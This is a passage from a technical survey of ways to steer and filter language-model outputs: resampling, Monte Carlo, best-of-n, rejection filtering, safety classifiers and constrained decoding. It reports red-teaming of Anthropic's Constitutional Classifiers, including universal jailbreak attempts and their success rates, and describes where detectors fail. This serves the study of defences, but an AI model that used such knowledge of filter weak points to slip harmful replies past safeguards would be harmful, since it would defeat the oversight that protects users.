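Importance resampling works with finished outputs and needs no value function. A program draws several outputs from a convenient distribution, called the proposal. It weights each output by the ratio of its (unscaled) tilted probability to its probability under the proposal, then picks one with probability proportional to its weight. Z drops out because only the weights' relative sizes matter. Zhao and colleagues explain that accuracy depends on how closely the proposal matches the tilted distribution. If the proposal rarely produces the outputs that the tilt favours, a handful of draws will probably not include them.

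Sequential Monte Carlo applies the same idea during generation. It takes a base model, a value function and a number N, and runs as follows:

1. Start N partial outputs, known as particles, from the same prompt.
2. Let the base model extend each of them by one step.
3. Weight each particle by its estimated value after the step divided by its estimated value before.
4. Draw N particles from this group with replacement, in proportion to their weights, so that unpromising ones tend to disappear and promising ones get copied.
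5. Repeat until the outputs are complete, using the real score at the last step, and draw one of them.

A poor value function does less lasting damage here than in controlled decoding, because the real score at the end corrects for earlier misjudgements. The distribution of the final output approaches the exact tilt as N grows, provided the errors in V are not too extreme. At smaller N, a bad estimate wastes particles. Weight degeneracy occurs when a few particles hold nearly all the weight. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu and Abdulsamad, 2026) uses a nested form of the algorithm to reduce it in language models that refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing from left to right.

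Guaranteeing accuracy can take a very large number of particles. Golowich and colleagues prove that with a perfect value function, the total variation distance from the tilt is at most H × √(C/N), where H is the number of steps, N is the number of particles, and C is the largest factor by which the exact rule ever raises a next step's probability. With H = 100 and C = 2, bringing this bound down to 0.1 takes two million particles. Real problems may need far fewer, since this is a worst case. But they also show that even with a perfect value function, the ordinary algorithm can need a number of particles proportional to √H, while drawing from the token rule would give an exact sample with one. Adding a rejection step removes this problem.

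Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, use the method to steer AI agents whose underlying models they can reach only through a company's interface. They first record a set of runs and train a small value network on them. Then they start 15 runs of the agent in parallel, dropping weak runs and copying strong ones at chosen steps. Compared with keeping the best of 15 independent runs, this raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 0.40 to 0.49 on an online shopping task, from 0.62 to 0.67 on science experiments and from 0.73 to 0.85 on a crafting game. With the stronger GPT-5.1, it lowered the crafting score from 0.89 to 0.79. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's runs were too alike to train the value network well, and that the method therefore dropped some good runs.

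They also simplify the network's training target. In theory, the target should be the logarithm of the average weight, but they use the total future reward of individual runs. The two can differ considerably. Suppose every continuation of one partial run has energy 1, while nine in ten continuations of another have energy 0 and the tenth has energy 10. Both have an average energy of 1, but at β = 1 their average weights are 0.37 and 0.90, so an exact tilt favours the second by a factor of about 2.4. In their tests, the simpler target performed well compared with the correct one.

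A method can score well on a task without sampling the tilted distribution accurately. Hwang and colleagues keep only the highest-reward run at the end, which is sensible for completing a task but doesn't produce a sample from the tilted distribution. Golowich and colleagues measured task performance and sampling accuracy separately. When they could compare the sampled distribution with the target, the value function's accuracy predicted the sampling error, consistent with their theory. On mathematics problems, sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles beat the best of 32 independent answers on most questions, but less accurate value functions often coincided with more correct answers.

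### Best-of-n and soft best-of-n

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling. The base model generates n complete replies independently, a scorer ranks them, and the program returns the top one. This requires no training beyond the scorer, but each returned reply takes n times as much compute to generate.

Best-of-n sampling from p produces a distribution q for which KL(q‖p) is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.6 nats for n = 100. Several papers treated this expression as the exact divergence until later work proved that it is only an upper bound. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) traces the proofs. The first assumed a finite number of outputs with no tied scores, and a later one allowed ties.

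If the scorer always ranks unwanted replies last, it selects one only when all n draws are unwanted, which has probability p(B)ⁿ. For p(B) = 0.01 and n = 4, that is one in 100 million. A two-valued tilt would need β ≈ 13.8 to reach the same probability. This result depends on the ranking, because a scorer that ranked some disclosure highest would select it whenever it was drawn.

Best-of-n can change the proportions of acceptable outputs. In the earlier example of four replies, ranking by energy with n = 4 gives the polite reply a probability of 97.4%, the curt one 2.55% and the rude one 0.01%, while disclosure falls to one in 10¹⁶. The divergence is 0.41 nats, below the limit of 0.64, but the ratio of polite to curt replies rises from 2:1 to about 38:1. If the scorer gave every acceptable reply the same score and broke ties at random, the acceptable replies would keep their base proportions.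 Best-of-n would then be a rejection filter that tries up to n times and releases an unwanted reply if every try fails.

Soft best-of-n differs from ordinary best-of-n only in the last step, where the program draws one of the n replies with probability proportional to exp(−βE) instead of returning the top one. This is importance resampling with the base model as the proposal. It approaches ordinary best-of-n as β grows with n fixed, and the exact tilt as n grows with β fixed. For rewards between 0 and 1, Aminian and colleagues show that its divergence from the base model is at most ln(n / (1 + (n − 1)exp(−β))), so either a small n or a small β keeps the change small.

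*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves how quickly the method approaches the tilt. Write p_n for the distribution it produces. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

KL(p_β‖p_n) ≤ sinh²(β/2) / n,

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows roughly exponentially. The shortfall in average reward, as a proportion of the tilt's own average, also shrinks at a rate of 1/n. The paper proves that the 1/n rate for the divergence can't be improved in general. At β = 2, a hundred draws guarantee a divergence below 0.014 nats. At β = 10, a guarantee of 0.01 nats takes about 550,000 draws, so the result is of little use for very strong tilts.

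The order of the distributions in the KL divergence matters again, because KL(p_β‖p_n) can be small even when soft best-of-n produces unwanted replies far more often than the exact tilt. Suppose p(B) = 0.1, the energy is 1 on B and 0 elsewhere, and β = 13.8. The exact tilt produces an unwanted reply about once in nine million. Soft best-of-2 produces one about 1% of the time, roughly 90,000 times as often, because both draws are unwanted that often and the program has to return one of them. Yet KL(p_β‖p_n) is only 0.01 nats. More draws solve the problem quickly in this case, since the lowest possible rate of unwanted replies is p(B)ⁿ, the probability that all n draws are unwanted.

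The same paper analyses a simplified case where a sequence's symbols are independent and its reward is the average of the symbols' rewards. In that case, choosing among whole sequences becomes inefficient as they get longer, because a single draw seldom has high-scoring symbols throughout. This fits the finding in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that choosing block by block reaches similar rewards with far fewer candidates.

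### Adjusting the tilt with a hard check

All these methods require a value for β. In the robot-arm experiments described earlier, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues adjust it automatically using a pass-or-fail check. At each control step, the system produces four short plans with β fixed, and a verifier tests each plan against the constraints. The system then adds 500 × (share of failed plans − 0.25) to β for the next step, keeping it between 0 and 10,000. Within those limits, β rises by 375 if all four plans fail and falls by 125 if none do.

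The program tilts the distribution through the random noise that the diffusion model turns into a plan. It repeatedly makes small changes to that noise, partly at random and partly in the direction that reduces the penalty. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule in which Z cancels. With β held fixed and enough repetitions, the plans would follow the exact tilt. The system makes only five changes per plan, so it gets an approximation. (Most image generators use a different approximation, called guidance.)

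The check also acts as a filter, because the arm follows a plan that has passed whenever there is one. This filtering accounted for most of the improvement. Without tilting or checking, the arm reached its goal without a violation in 6% of runs, averaged over three layouts. Filtering alone raised this to 61.3%. Adding a tilt with β fixed at 10 gained only about three more percentage points, while a tilt with adjusted β gained about 21 and cut the average number of moments in violation from 3.17 per run with checking alone to 0.73. The adjusted tilt took about a second per decision, compared with 0.7 seconds for a rival method that pushes plans back into the permitted region during generation. That method succeeded less often, in 71.3% of runs, but it did better than the tilt on the hardest layout once both had a safety margin of 2.5 centimetres.

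It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from adjusting β and how much from using a larger β. On the hardest layout with the safety margin, 84% of runs succeeded with β fixed at 1,000 and 90% with β adjusted, a difference smaller than the statistical uncertainty. The feedback may mostly remove the need to find a good value in advance. It also failed to hold the failure rate at its target, since about a quarter of plans failed whether the target was 5%, 25% or 50%.

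In about 5% of decisions without the safety margin, no plan passed even after ten extra rounds of changes. The arm then continued with its previous plan for up to three moments before taking the first step of the new plan whose worst violation was smallest.

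## Rejection filtering of finished outputs

The pass-or-fail check on the robot arm's plans is a simple case of rejection filtering. The method needs only finished outputs and a detector, so developers can use it with a model whose probabilities they can't access. It is a version of rejection sampling from statistics.

### Drawing until something passes

For a given prompt, the program runs as follows:

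1. Draw a complete output x from the base model.
2. Run the detector on x.
3. If the detector accepts x, return it and stop.
4. If the detector flags x, discard it and go back to step 1.
5. After T flagged outputs in a row, stop and return a fixed refusal.

Let s be the total probability, under the base model, of the outputs that the detector accepts. The program returns a particular accepted output x on the first draw with probability p(x). To return it on the second draw, it must first draw something that the detector flags, so the probability is (1 − s) p(x). On the third draw it is (1 − s)² p(x). Adding up all T terms gives

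p(x) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵀ) / s.

The factor after p(x) is the same for every accepted output, so these outputs keep their relative probabilities from the base model. Leaving refusals aside, they follow the truncated distribution p(x)/s described earlier, for any T.

Suppose there is no limit on T, and let N be the average number of draws. The program makes one draw, and with probability 1 − s the detector rejects it and the program starts over. Therefore N = 1 + (1 − s)N, which gives N = 1/s. A detector that accepts 99% of outputs requires about 1% more generation, and one that accepts 1% requires a hundred draws per reply on average.

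The acceptance rate varies from prompt to prompt, and averaging it can be misleading. Suppose the detector accepts everything for 99 prompts in 100, but only one output in a thousand for the last. The average acceptance rate is 99%, which suggests 1.01 draws per reply. The true average is 11, because the last prompt needs a thousand draws. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, point out that a strict filter for toxic text might need a hundred million draws on certain prompts. (For formal rules, adaptive rejection sampling avoids much of this waste by rejecting single tokens.)

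Welbl and colleagues drew up to four samples and, if none passed the filter, returned the least toxic one instead of refusing. They used a second classifier to measure the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic. The filter reduced this share from 44% to 5% for harmless prompts, but only from 87% to 31% for toxic prompts. Some of the remaining toxicity probably comes from returning a toxic text when all four samples are toxic, and some from disagreements between the two classifiers.

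A refusal avoids that problem but adds a new outcome, with probability (1 − s)ᵀ. If the detector accepts half of the outputs for some prompt (s = 0.5), the system refuses half the time when it allows one draw (T = 1) and about 3% of the time when it allows five (T = 5). Refusing can move the distribution much further than redrawing does. Suppose the base model would have given that exact refusal once in 10,000 replies. Raising its probability to one half adds 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.0001), or about 4.3 nats, to KL(q‖p), whereas redrawing until an output passes gives a KL divergence of −ln 0.5, or about 0.7 nats.

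### What gets past the detector

An unwanted output reaches the user if the model draws it and the detector misses it. On a single draw this has probability p(B)f, where f is the miss rate. The model draws an acceptable output that passes with probability (1 − p(B))(1 − a), where a is the false-alarm rate. These two add up to s, so the residual probability among the outputs that the program returns is

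p(B)f / (p(B)f + (1 − p(B))(1 − a)).

In a million draws with p(B) = 0.001, f = 0.01 and a = 0.005, the model produces 1,000 unwanted outputs, and the detector passes 10 of them. Of the 999,000 acceptable outputs, it blocks 4,995 and passes 994,005. The residual probability is 10/994,015, or about one in 99,400, compared with one in 1,000 before filtering. About five in six of the discarded outputs are acceptable, but that may not matter much to the developer, because the program needs only 1.006 draws per reply on average.

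False alarms raise the residual probability of an unwanted output, because each redraw is another chance to draw one that the detector misses. The filter multiplies the odds of an unwanted output by f/(1 − a), where f is the detector's miss rate and a is its false-alarm rate. With a at 0.005 the effect of false alarms is negligible, but a detector that blocked 90% of acceptable outputs would leave a residual probability about ten times as high as one with no false alarms. If the system refuses after one flagged draw instead of redrawing, the chance that a user sees an unwanted output is p(B)f, regardless of the false-alarm rate.

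The formula uses a single miss rate, f, which is an average over different kinds of unwanted output. Suppose that 99% of the shop assistant's disclosures are in digits and 1% are in words, and that the detector catches all those in digits and none in words. The miss rate is again 0.01. But the detector accepts any spelled-out card number, so no redraw follows, and raising T from 3 to 300 doesn't help. Running the same detector twice on each reply doesn't help either, since it gives the same answer both times. For a prompt whose unwanted replies are all in words, the miss rate is 1 and the filter gives no protection. A developer can limit f by calibrating the detector's threshold on labelled examples, but the limit applies only to outputs that resemble those examples.

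Real detectors have consistent blind spots. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models as hate-speech detectors on a standard set of sentences. One of them, Hy4 Preview, often missed hateful statements about women and tended to miss respelled versions of the same statements too. The correlation between its errors on an original and on its respelling was 0.55. Different detectors can also share errors. All four models got the same sentence wrong 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, though most of these shared errors were false alarms on insults to individuals, which the test set does not count as hate speech. Adding a second detector therefore usually leaves a higher miss rate than the product of the two detectors' miss rates.

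### Filters in deployed systems

The filters that AI companies run on their products differ from this procedure in several ways. The best-documented examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), designed to keep a model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The developers train the classifiers on examples that a language model generates from this list.

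One classifier checks the prompt. Another checks the reply as the model writes it, estimating after each token whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply without generating a new one, but the user may already have read the beginning. In a test on 10,000 attempts to get forbidden information, the system stopped the text too late in 1.17% of cases. A software fault in an early version also let up to 128 more tokens reach users after the classifier had flagged a reply.

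Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and their most quoted results come from both. To test the first, a strict prototype, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None submitted a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

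The second version covered chemical weapons only and was much less strict. It reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. People did not spend thousands of hours attacking this version.

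*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses an "exchange classifier", which judges the prompt and reply together. This helps because some replies look harmless until one reads the question. But the classifier was larger and ran on every reply, so the system used about 50% more compute than its predecessor.

A cascade reduced the computation needed for filtering. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because they lead to a second check, not a refusal. Its misses matter more because the second stage never checks them. In the production version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier evaluates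 the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The combination probably worked well because the probe's errors overlapped less with the second classifier's than another ordinary classifier's errors did.

The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

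| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious failures found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the production version's rate is based on a single discovery in about 1,700 hours of testing. The true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 36,000, which is worse than the oldest design's measured rate. No tester in the programme found a method that got the production version to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but they needed substantial effort and automated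 tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. Most of that drop can't be due to the new design, since their retrained version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The production system's 0.05% rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage, so the system refused roughly one in 110 of the exchanges that reached that stage.

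These figures can't go directly into the formula for residual probability. The refusal rate is only an upper bound on the rate of false alarms, because it also counts correct refusals. Nobody has published how often real users elicit harmful replies, and the success rate of test attacks is a miss rate only for those attacks. Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most refusals are false alarms if fewer than one exchange in 4,000 is harmful, however good the detector is.

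*Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip for language models, describes a similar cascade at OpenAI, in which small classifiers select what a slower reasoning model examines. OpenAI sometimes runs that model asynchronously to avoid delaying the reply. A check that finishes after the user has read the text can lead to a warning or a ban, but it does not remove the output.

### Where the false alarms fall

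A classifier can have a low overall rate of false alarms but a high rate on particular subjects. The 2025 Anthropic classifiers for chemical weapons blocked an extra 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, about nine times the increase for traffic as a whole. They blocked 1.5% of a standard set of chemistry exam questions and 26% of a harder, graduate-level set. Sharma and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical material, because larger classifiers generally made fewer of them. That seems plausible, but the probe in the newer system also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did.

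When the system redraws rejected outputs, uneven false alarms also change the proportions of the acceptable outputs. If a detector blocks 40% of acceptable replies in one dialect and none in another, the first dialect becomes 40% rarer relative to the second. The loss is easy to overlook because users see fluent replies in the other dialect instead of refusals.

Loss per token, a common measure of language models, can fail to reveal that a filter discards too much. It is the average of −ln of the probability that a model gives to each successive token of some real text. Welbl and colleagues consider a filter that accepts a flagged text with a small probability ε instead of never. They prove that such a filter can't raise the loss on a text of n tokens by more than −(ln ε)/n. For ε = 10⁻⁸ and 500 tokens, the limit is 0.037 nats per token, while their unfiltered model's loss was about 2.4.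 A filter could therefore discard almost every text about actresses and barely raise the loss.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews early evidence that detectors of offensive language treat some groups' speech worse. Studies in 2018 and 2019 found that identity terms could falsely signal toxicity, and that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive.

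Two studies in 2021 showed that language models inherit the errors of toxicity classifiers when developers use those classifiers to make the models less toxic. Welbl and colleagues found that a widely used classifier gave 27.9% of tweets in African American English a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of their model's texts but in 4.1% of those that scored as toxic. A model they trained only on text with low toxicity scores lost more of its ability to predict text about women and ethnic minorities, and text in African American English.

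Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar results with other methods. One method steers the model during generation. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. They also tried output filtering, which kept the least toxic of ten replies. Human judges rated the results of all the methods lower when the prompts were in African American English. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Annotators often mistook the dialect for rudeness, and many truly toxic comments mention the minorities they attack.

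Those models are long obsolete, but newer measurements show that part of the problem remains. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They too often blocked counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and content related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, but missed hatred expressed in coded language.

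Some filters treat the same request differently depending on its dialect. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested image-generator filters that read the user's prompt rather than the finished picture. They had a language model rewrite thousands of prompts in five dialects while keeping the meaning. An open-source filter blocked 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate was almost unchanged for Indian English and fell to 8% for Jamaican English. Random typing errors that altered the prompts by a similar amount barely changed the rate. OpenAI's moderation service raised almost no false alarms in any dialect, but it caught somewhat fewer harmful prompts in most of them.

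The same paper has encouraging evidence on the cause. When the researchers trained a filter only on standard American English, its false-alarm rates on the dialects differed from its rate on standard English by 11.5 percentage points on average. The gap disappeared when the training data contained equal amounts of all six varieties. Native speakers did not write or check the prompts, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to real users.

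Wang and Song separate the effect of an identity word from that of the sentence around it. One of their four models, GLM-5.3-Flash, raised false alarms on 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and on at most 3.6% for any other group. When they compared sentences that differed only in the group named, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes for only some groups. The differences in misses were more persistent. On hateful sentences matched in the same way, two of the models missed those about women more often than those about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. For these models at least, mentioning a minority causes fewer false alarms than the older studies suggest.

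### Training the model to avoid borderline outputs

Developers can also adapt the model to its filter, commonly by training the model so that the filter blocks it less often. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that this can push outputs to just below the filter's threshold, where the filter makes the most mistakes. Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, trains the model to produce outputs that score away from the threshold, on either side.

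A rejection filter can be assessed by the value of each output to the user and to society. Let t be the filter's estimate of the probability that an output is unsafe, and suppose the system blocks the output when t is at least τ. An output that the system shows benefits the user by u and does society 1 unit of harm if it is unsafe, so its expected value is u − t. Blocking a safe output harms the user by λ, so a blocked output has an expected value of −(1 − t)λ. If u is constant, the expected value falls as t rises towards τ and increases again beyond it, so it is lowest at the threshold.

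However, a reply exactly on the threshold is worse than one just below it. With u = 1, λ = 1 and a threshold of τ = 0.5, a certainly safe reply is worth 1, one just below the threshold about 0.5, one exactly on it −0.5, and a certainly unsafe one 0. A borderline reply that passes the filter is still worth more than one the filter is sure to block.

For training, Ball and Haupt use the reward u + t when t is at least 0.5 and u − t when it is lower, with a separate reward model supplying u. Unlike the value formula, this reward gives a certainly unsafe reply (t = 1) one point more than an equally helpful, certainly safe one (t = 0). A second version leaves out u and uses −(1 − t) above the threshold and −t below it, which scores both extremes equally. Both versions include a KL penalty, so the training aims at a tilt of the base model, which the filter then truncates.

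The researchers trained four small models on 7,880 prompts, a mixture of jailbreak attempts, harmful questions and ordinary requests. The filter was Llama Guard 2, an openly available safety classifier. GPT-4.1 then rated replies to 1,000 new prompts for harmfulness (0 to 3) and helpfulness (1 to 4). The filter was active for all the models, including the untrained ones.

| Model | Harm: untrained | Harm: with u | Harm: without u | Help: untrained | Help: with u | Help: without u |
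|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 2.13 | 2.26 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.80 |

Harmfulness fell in every case, and helpfulness mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. The exception was the smallest model, which learned to refuse almost everything when the reward did not include u.

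A third version rewarded the model for answering unsafe prompts in a more obviously unsafe way, so that the filter could catch those answers more easily. The filter blocked 305 of the 14-billion-parameter model's replies instead of 33, but the model's harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27. The model had unlearned some of its refusals, and the filter missed some of the replies that replaced them.

Avoiding the threshold may not have produced the improvements. Ball and Haupt criticise training a model simply to lower t, but they did not train one that way, so ordinary safety training against the same filter might have done as well. They acknowledge that their method also relies on the filter being more accurate far from its threshold. If the filter confidently rates an unwanted reply as safe, t is close to zero and the training does nothing to discourage that reply.

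## Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding checks text as the model writes it and blocks each token that would break a formal rule. A filter on finished outputs, by contrast, wastes the computation spent on every output it rejects. Developers mostly use constrained decoding to get text that another program can read, but it can also keep particular strings and commands out of a reply. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) notes that the method is widely used, including in OpenAI's commercial service.

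### From a rule to a mask

The rule has to be precise enough for a program to apply. *Imprompt* (2026) defines a string constraint as a decidable property of strings, which means that a program can determine whether any given string satisfies it. Constrained decoding also requires checking whether unfinished text can still be extended into a string that satisfies the rule.

Developers can write simple rules as regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns of characters. Software converts the expression into a finite automaton, which Dang and Ermon (2026) describe in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* as a set of states with labelled transitions between them. The automaton begins in a start state, follows one transition for each symbol it reads, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state.

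At each step of generation, a program works out where every token in the vocabulary would lead from the current state. It allows a token if an accepting state is still reachable afterwards, and it allows the token that ends the text only in an accepting state. The list of allowed and blocked tokens is called a mask. The program sets the probability of every blocked token to zero, divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, and draws a token.

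Constrained decoding is commonly used for tool calls, which are short texts a language model writes to have another program do something. Tool calls are often in JSON, a format made of braces, field names and values. The developer supplies a schema that lists the fields and what each may contain. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a guarantee that the model will not omit a required field or invent a value outside a fixed list. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same technique for tool inputs, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* extends the guarantee to tool names.

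Suppose the shop's assistant may track parcels and open returns but may not pay refunds. With three-digit order numbers, the schema becomes this regular expression, where the vertical bar means "or":

`\{"tool":"(track|return)","order":[0-9]{3}\}`

The table follows one call, with invented probabilities and only the steps where the model has a real choice.

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | After masking |
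|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Sure` 0.60, `{"` 0.40 | `{"` 1 |
| `{"tool":"` | `refund` 0.50, `return` 0.30, `track` 0.15, tokens that fit neither permitted name 0.05 | `return` 0.67, `track` 0.33 |
| `{"tool":"return","order":` | `481` 0.90, `48` 0.05, `null` 0.05 | `481` 0.95, `48` 0.05 |
| `{"tool":"return","order":481` | `}` 0.97, `7` 0.03 | `}` 1 |

The token `48` stays available because a third digit can still follow it. The customer probably wanted a refund, but the mask forces the assistant to choose a return or a parcel search, even if neither makes sense. A third permitted value, such as `none`, would let the assistant decline. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the reply matches the schema unless the model refuses or the reply is cut short.

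A finite automaton can't check brackets nested to any depth, because it has a fixed number of states. A context-free grammar can describe such text, using rules that build strings out of smaller parts. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, compile a grammar into a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to track unfinished parts. They prove that two grammars for the same set of strings always produce the same mask, although one may take far more computation than the other. Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders saying that the first request with a new schema is slow because the company has to turn the schema into a grammar.

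### Why masking distorts the distribution

A mask keeps invalid strings out, but it doesn't generally produce the truncated distribution, as in the earlier example of the banned word "bad". *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives another small example. A model writes five bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every string has probability 1/32. The rule allows any string that begins with 1, but a string that begins with 0 must continue with only 0s. This leaves 17 valid strings, 00000 and the sixteen that begin with 1, and truncation would give each of them probability 1/17.

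With a mask, both bits are allowed at the first step because each can begin a valid string, so the program writes 0 half the time. After a first 0, it blocks every 1, so the output must be 00000. That string therefore has probability 1/2, and the other sixteen valid strings have probability 1/32 each.

Truncation diverges from the base model by −ln(17/32), or 0.63 nats, and the mask diverges by 1.39 nats. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the mask's divergence comes from adding up the changes at each step, where each change is −ln of the allowed tokens' total probability. In this example, half of the outputs pass through four steps where that probability is 1/2, which adds 4 × ln 2, or 2.77 nats. The other half add nothing, so the average is 1.39 nats.

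The exact correction is the token rule for tilting, with a weight of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for all others. The value function becomes h(s), the probability that the base model, continuing from the partial output s, ends with a valid string. The next token v then gets a probability of

p(v | prefix) × h(prefix, v) / h(prefix).

For the five bits, h is 17/32 at the start, 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The correct probability of beginning with 0 is therefore 1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17.

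A mask blocks a token if h is zero and treats all the others as equally likely to lead to a valid ending. Alpay and Senturk prove that the mask gives the correct probabilities at a step exactly when h is the same for every allowed token. In the tool call, this condition roughly holds if a valid order number is about as likely after `track` as after `return`. Alpay and Senturk also prove that the KL divergence from the correct probabilities to the masked ones at each step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest h to the smallest among the allowed tokens. For the first of the five bits, this limit is ln 16, or 2.77 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.75 nats.

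Masking can promote an output to which the model gave almost no probability. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and Li (2025) had a model complete a line of code that computes the rank of a matrix. The model gave a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, a command missing from the specified version of the software. It gave 19.21% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. When a mask allowed only existing commands, `matrix_power` rose to 57.70%. The mask allowed `matrix_` because some existing commands begin that way. After `matrix_`, the model gave 99.59% of the probability to `rank`, which the mask blocked, and `power` was the most likely of the few continuations left.

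A mask's overall effect depends on how often the model would otherwise draw a blocked token. Suppose the model runs with and without the mask, using the same random draws for as long as they are allowed. The two outputs can differ only if the unmasked model draws a blocked token, which makes its output invalid. The mask therefore changes at most a share of outputs equal to the probability of the excluded set under the unmasked model. If a rule excludes something that happens once in a million replies, the mask changes only about one reply in a million.

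Format rules can be much more disruptive, because the model may rarely follow the format unaided. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measured the total variation distance between the masked and truncated distributions for the model Qwen3-8B. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings. For balanced strings of sixteen brackets, which the model would produce about once in ten million unmasked attempts, the distance was 0.996, so the two distributions hardly overlapped. (In another test with the same bracket rule it was 0.42, so the result depends heavily on the set-up.)

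A mask that changes few replies can still change them badly. Suppose that 1% of the shop assistant's replies begin to recite a card number, and that after fifteen digits the base model writes the sixteenth 99.9% of the time. A ban on sixteen digits in a row leaves the other 99% of replies alone, but the 1% still contain the first fifteen digits, from which anyone can usually calculate the last. Exact truncation would leave such fragments in only about one reply in 100,000, because it makes the assistant less likely to start reciting the number. A developer who uses a mask should therefore ban much shorter runs of digits.

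### Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling

Computing h exactly would remove the distortion, but Nie and colleagues prove that this is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, even with a model that ignores context. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a difficult puzzle, which no known method can do efficiently.

Plain rejection sampling gives the truncated distribution without computing h, but it can be extremely slow. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write test scripts for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 satisfied the grammar.

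Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling, or CARS, is just as exact and wastes fewer draws. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, store invalid beginnings in a trie, a tree in which texts that start the same way share a branch. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an empty trie.
2. Draw a complete output from the base model, leaving out everything that starts with a recorded beginning and rescaling the rest.
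3. Return the output if it is valid and discard it otherwise.
4. Retrace the output up to its first violation, if it has one. At each position, record every next token that the rule forbids there, including those the model didn't draw.
5. Subtract the probability of the new entries from the branches that lead to them, then return to step 2.

For each partial text u in the trie, the program stores the probability that the base model would continue from u without producing a recorded beginning. To draw the next token, it multiplies the model's probability for each token by the value stored for u plus that token, then divides by the value stored for u. This is the exact correction with the stored value in place of h. The stored values start at 1, which is too high, and fall towards h as the trie fills up.

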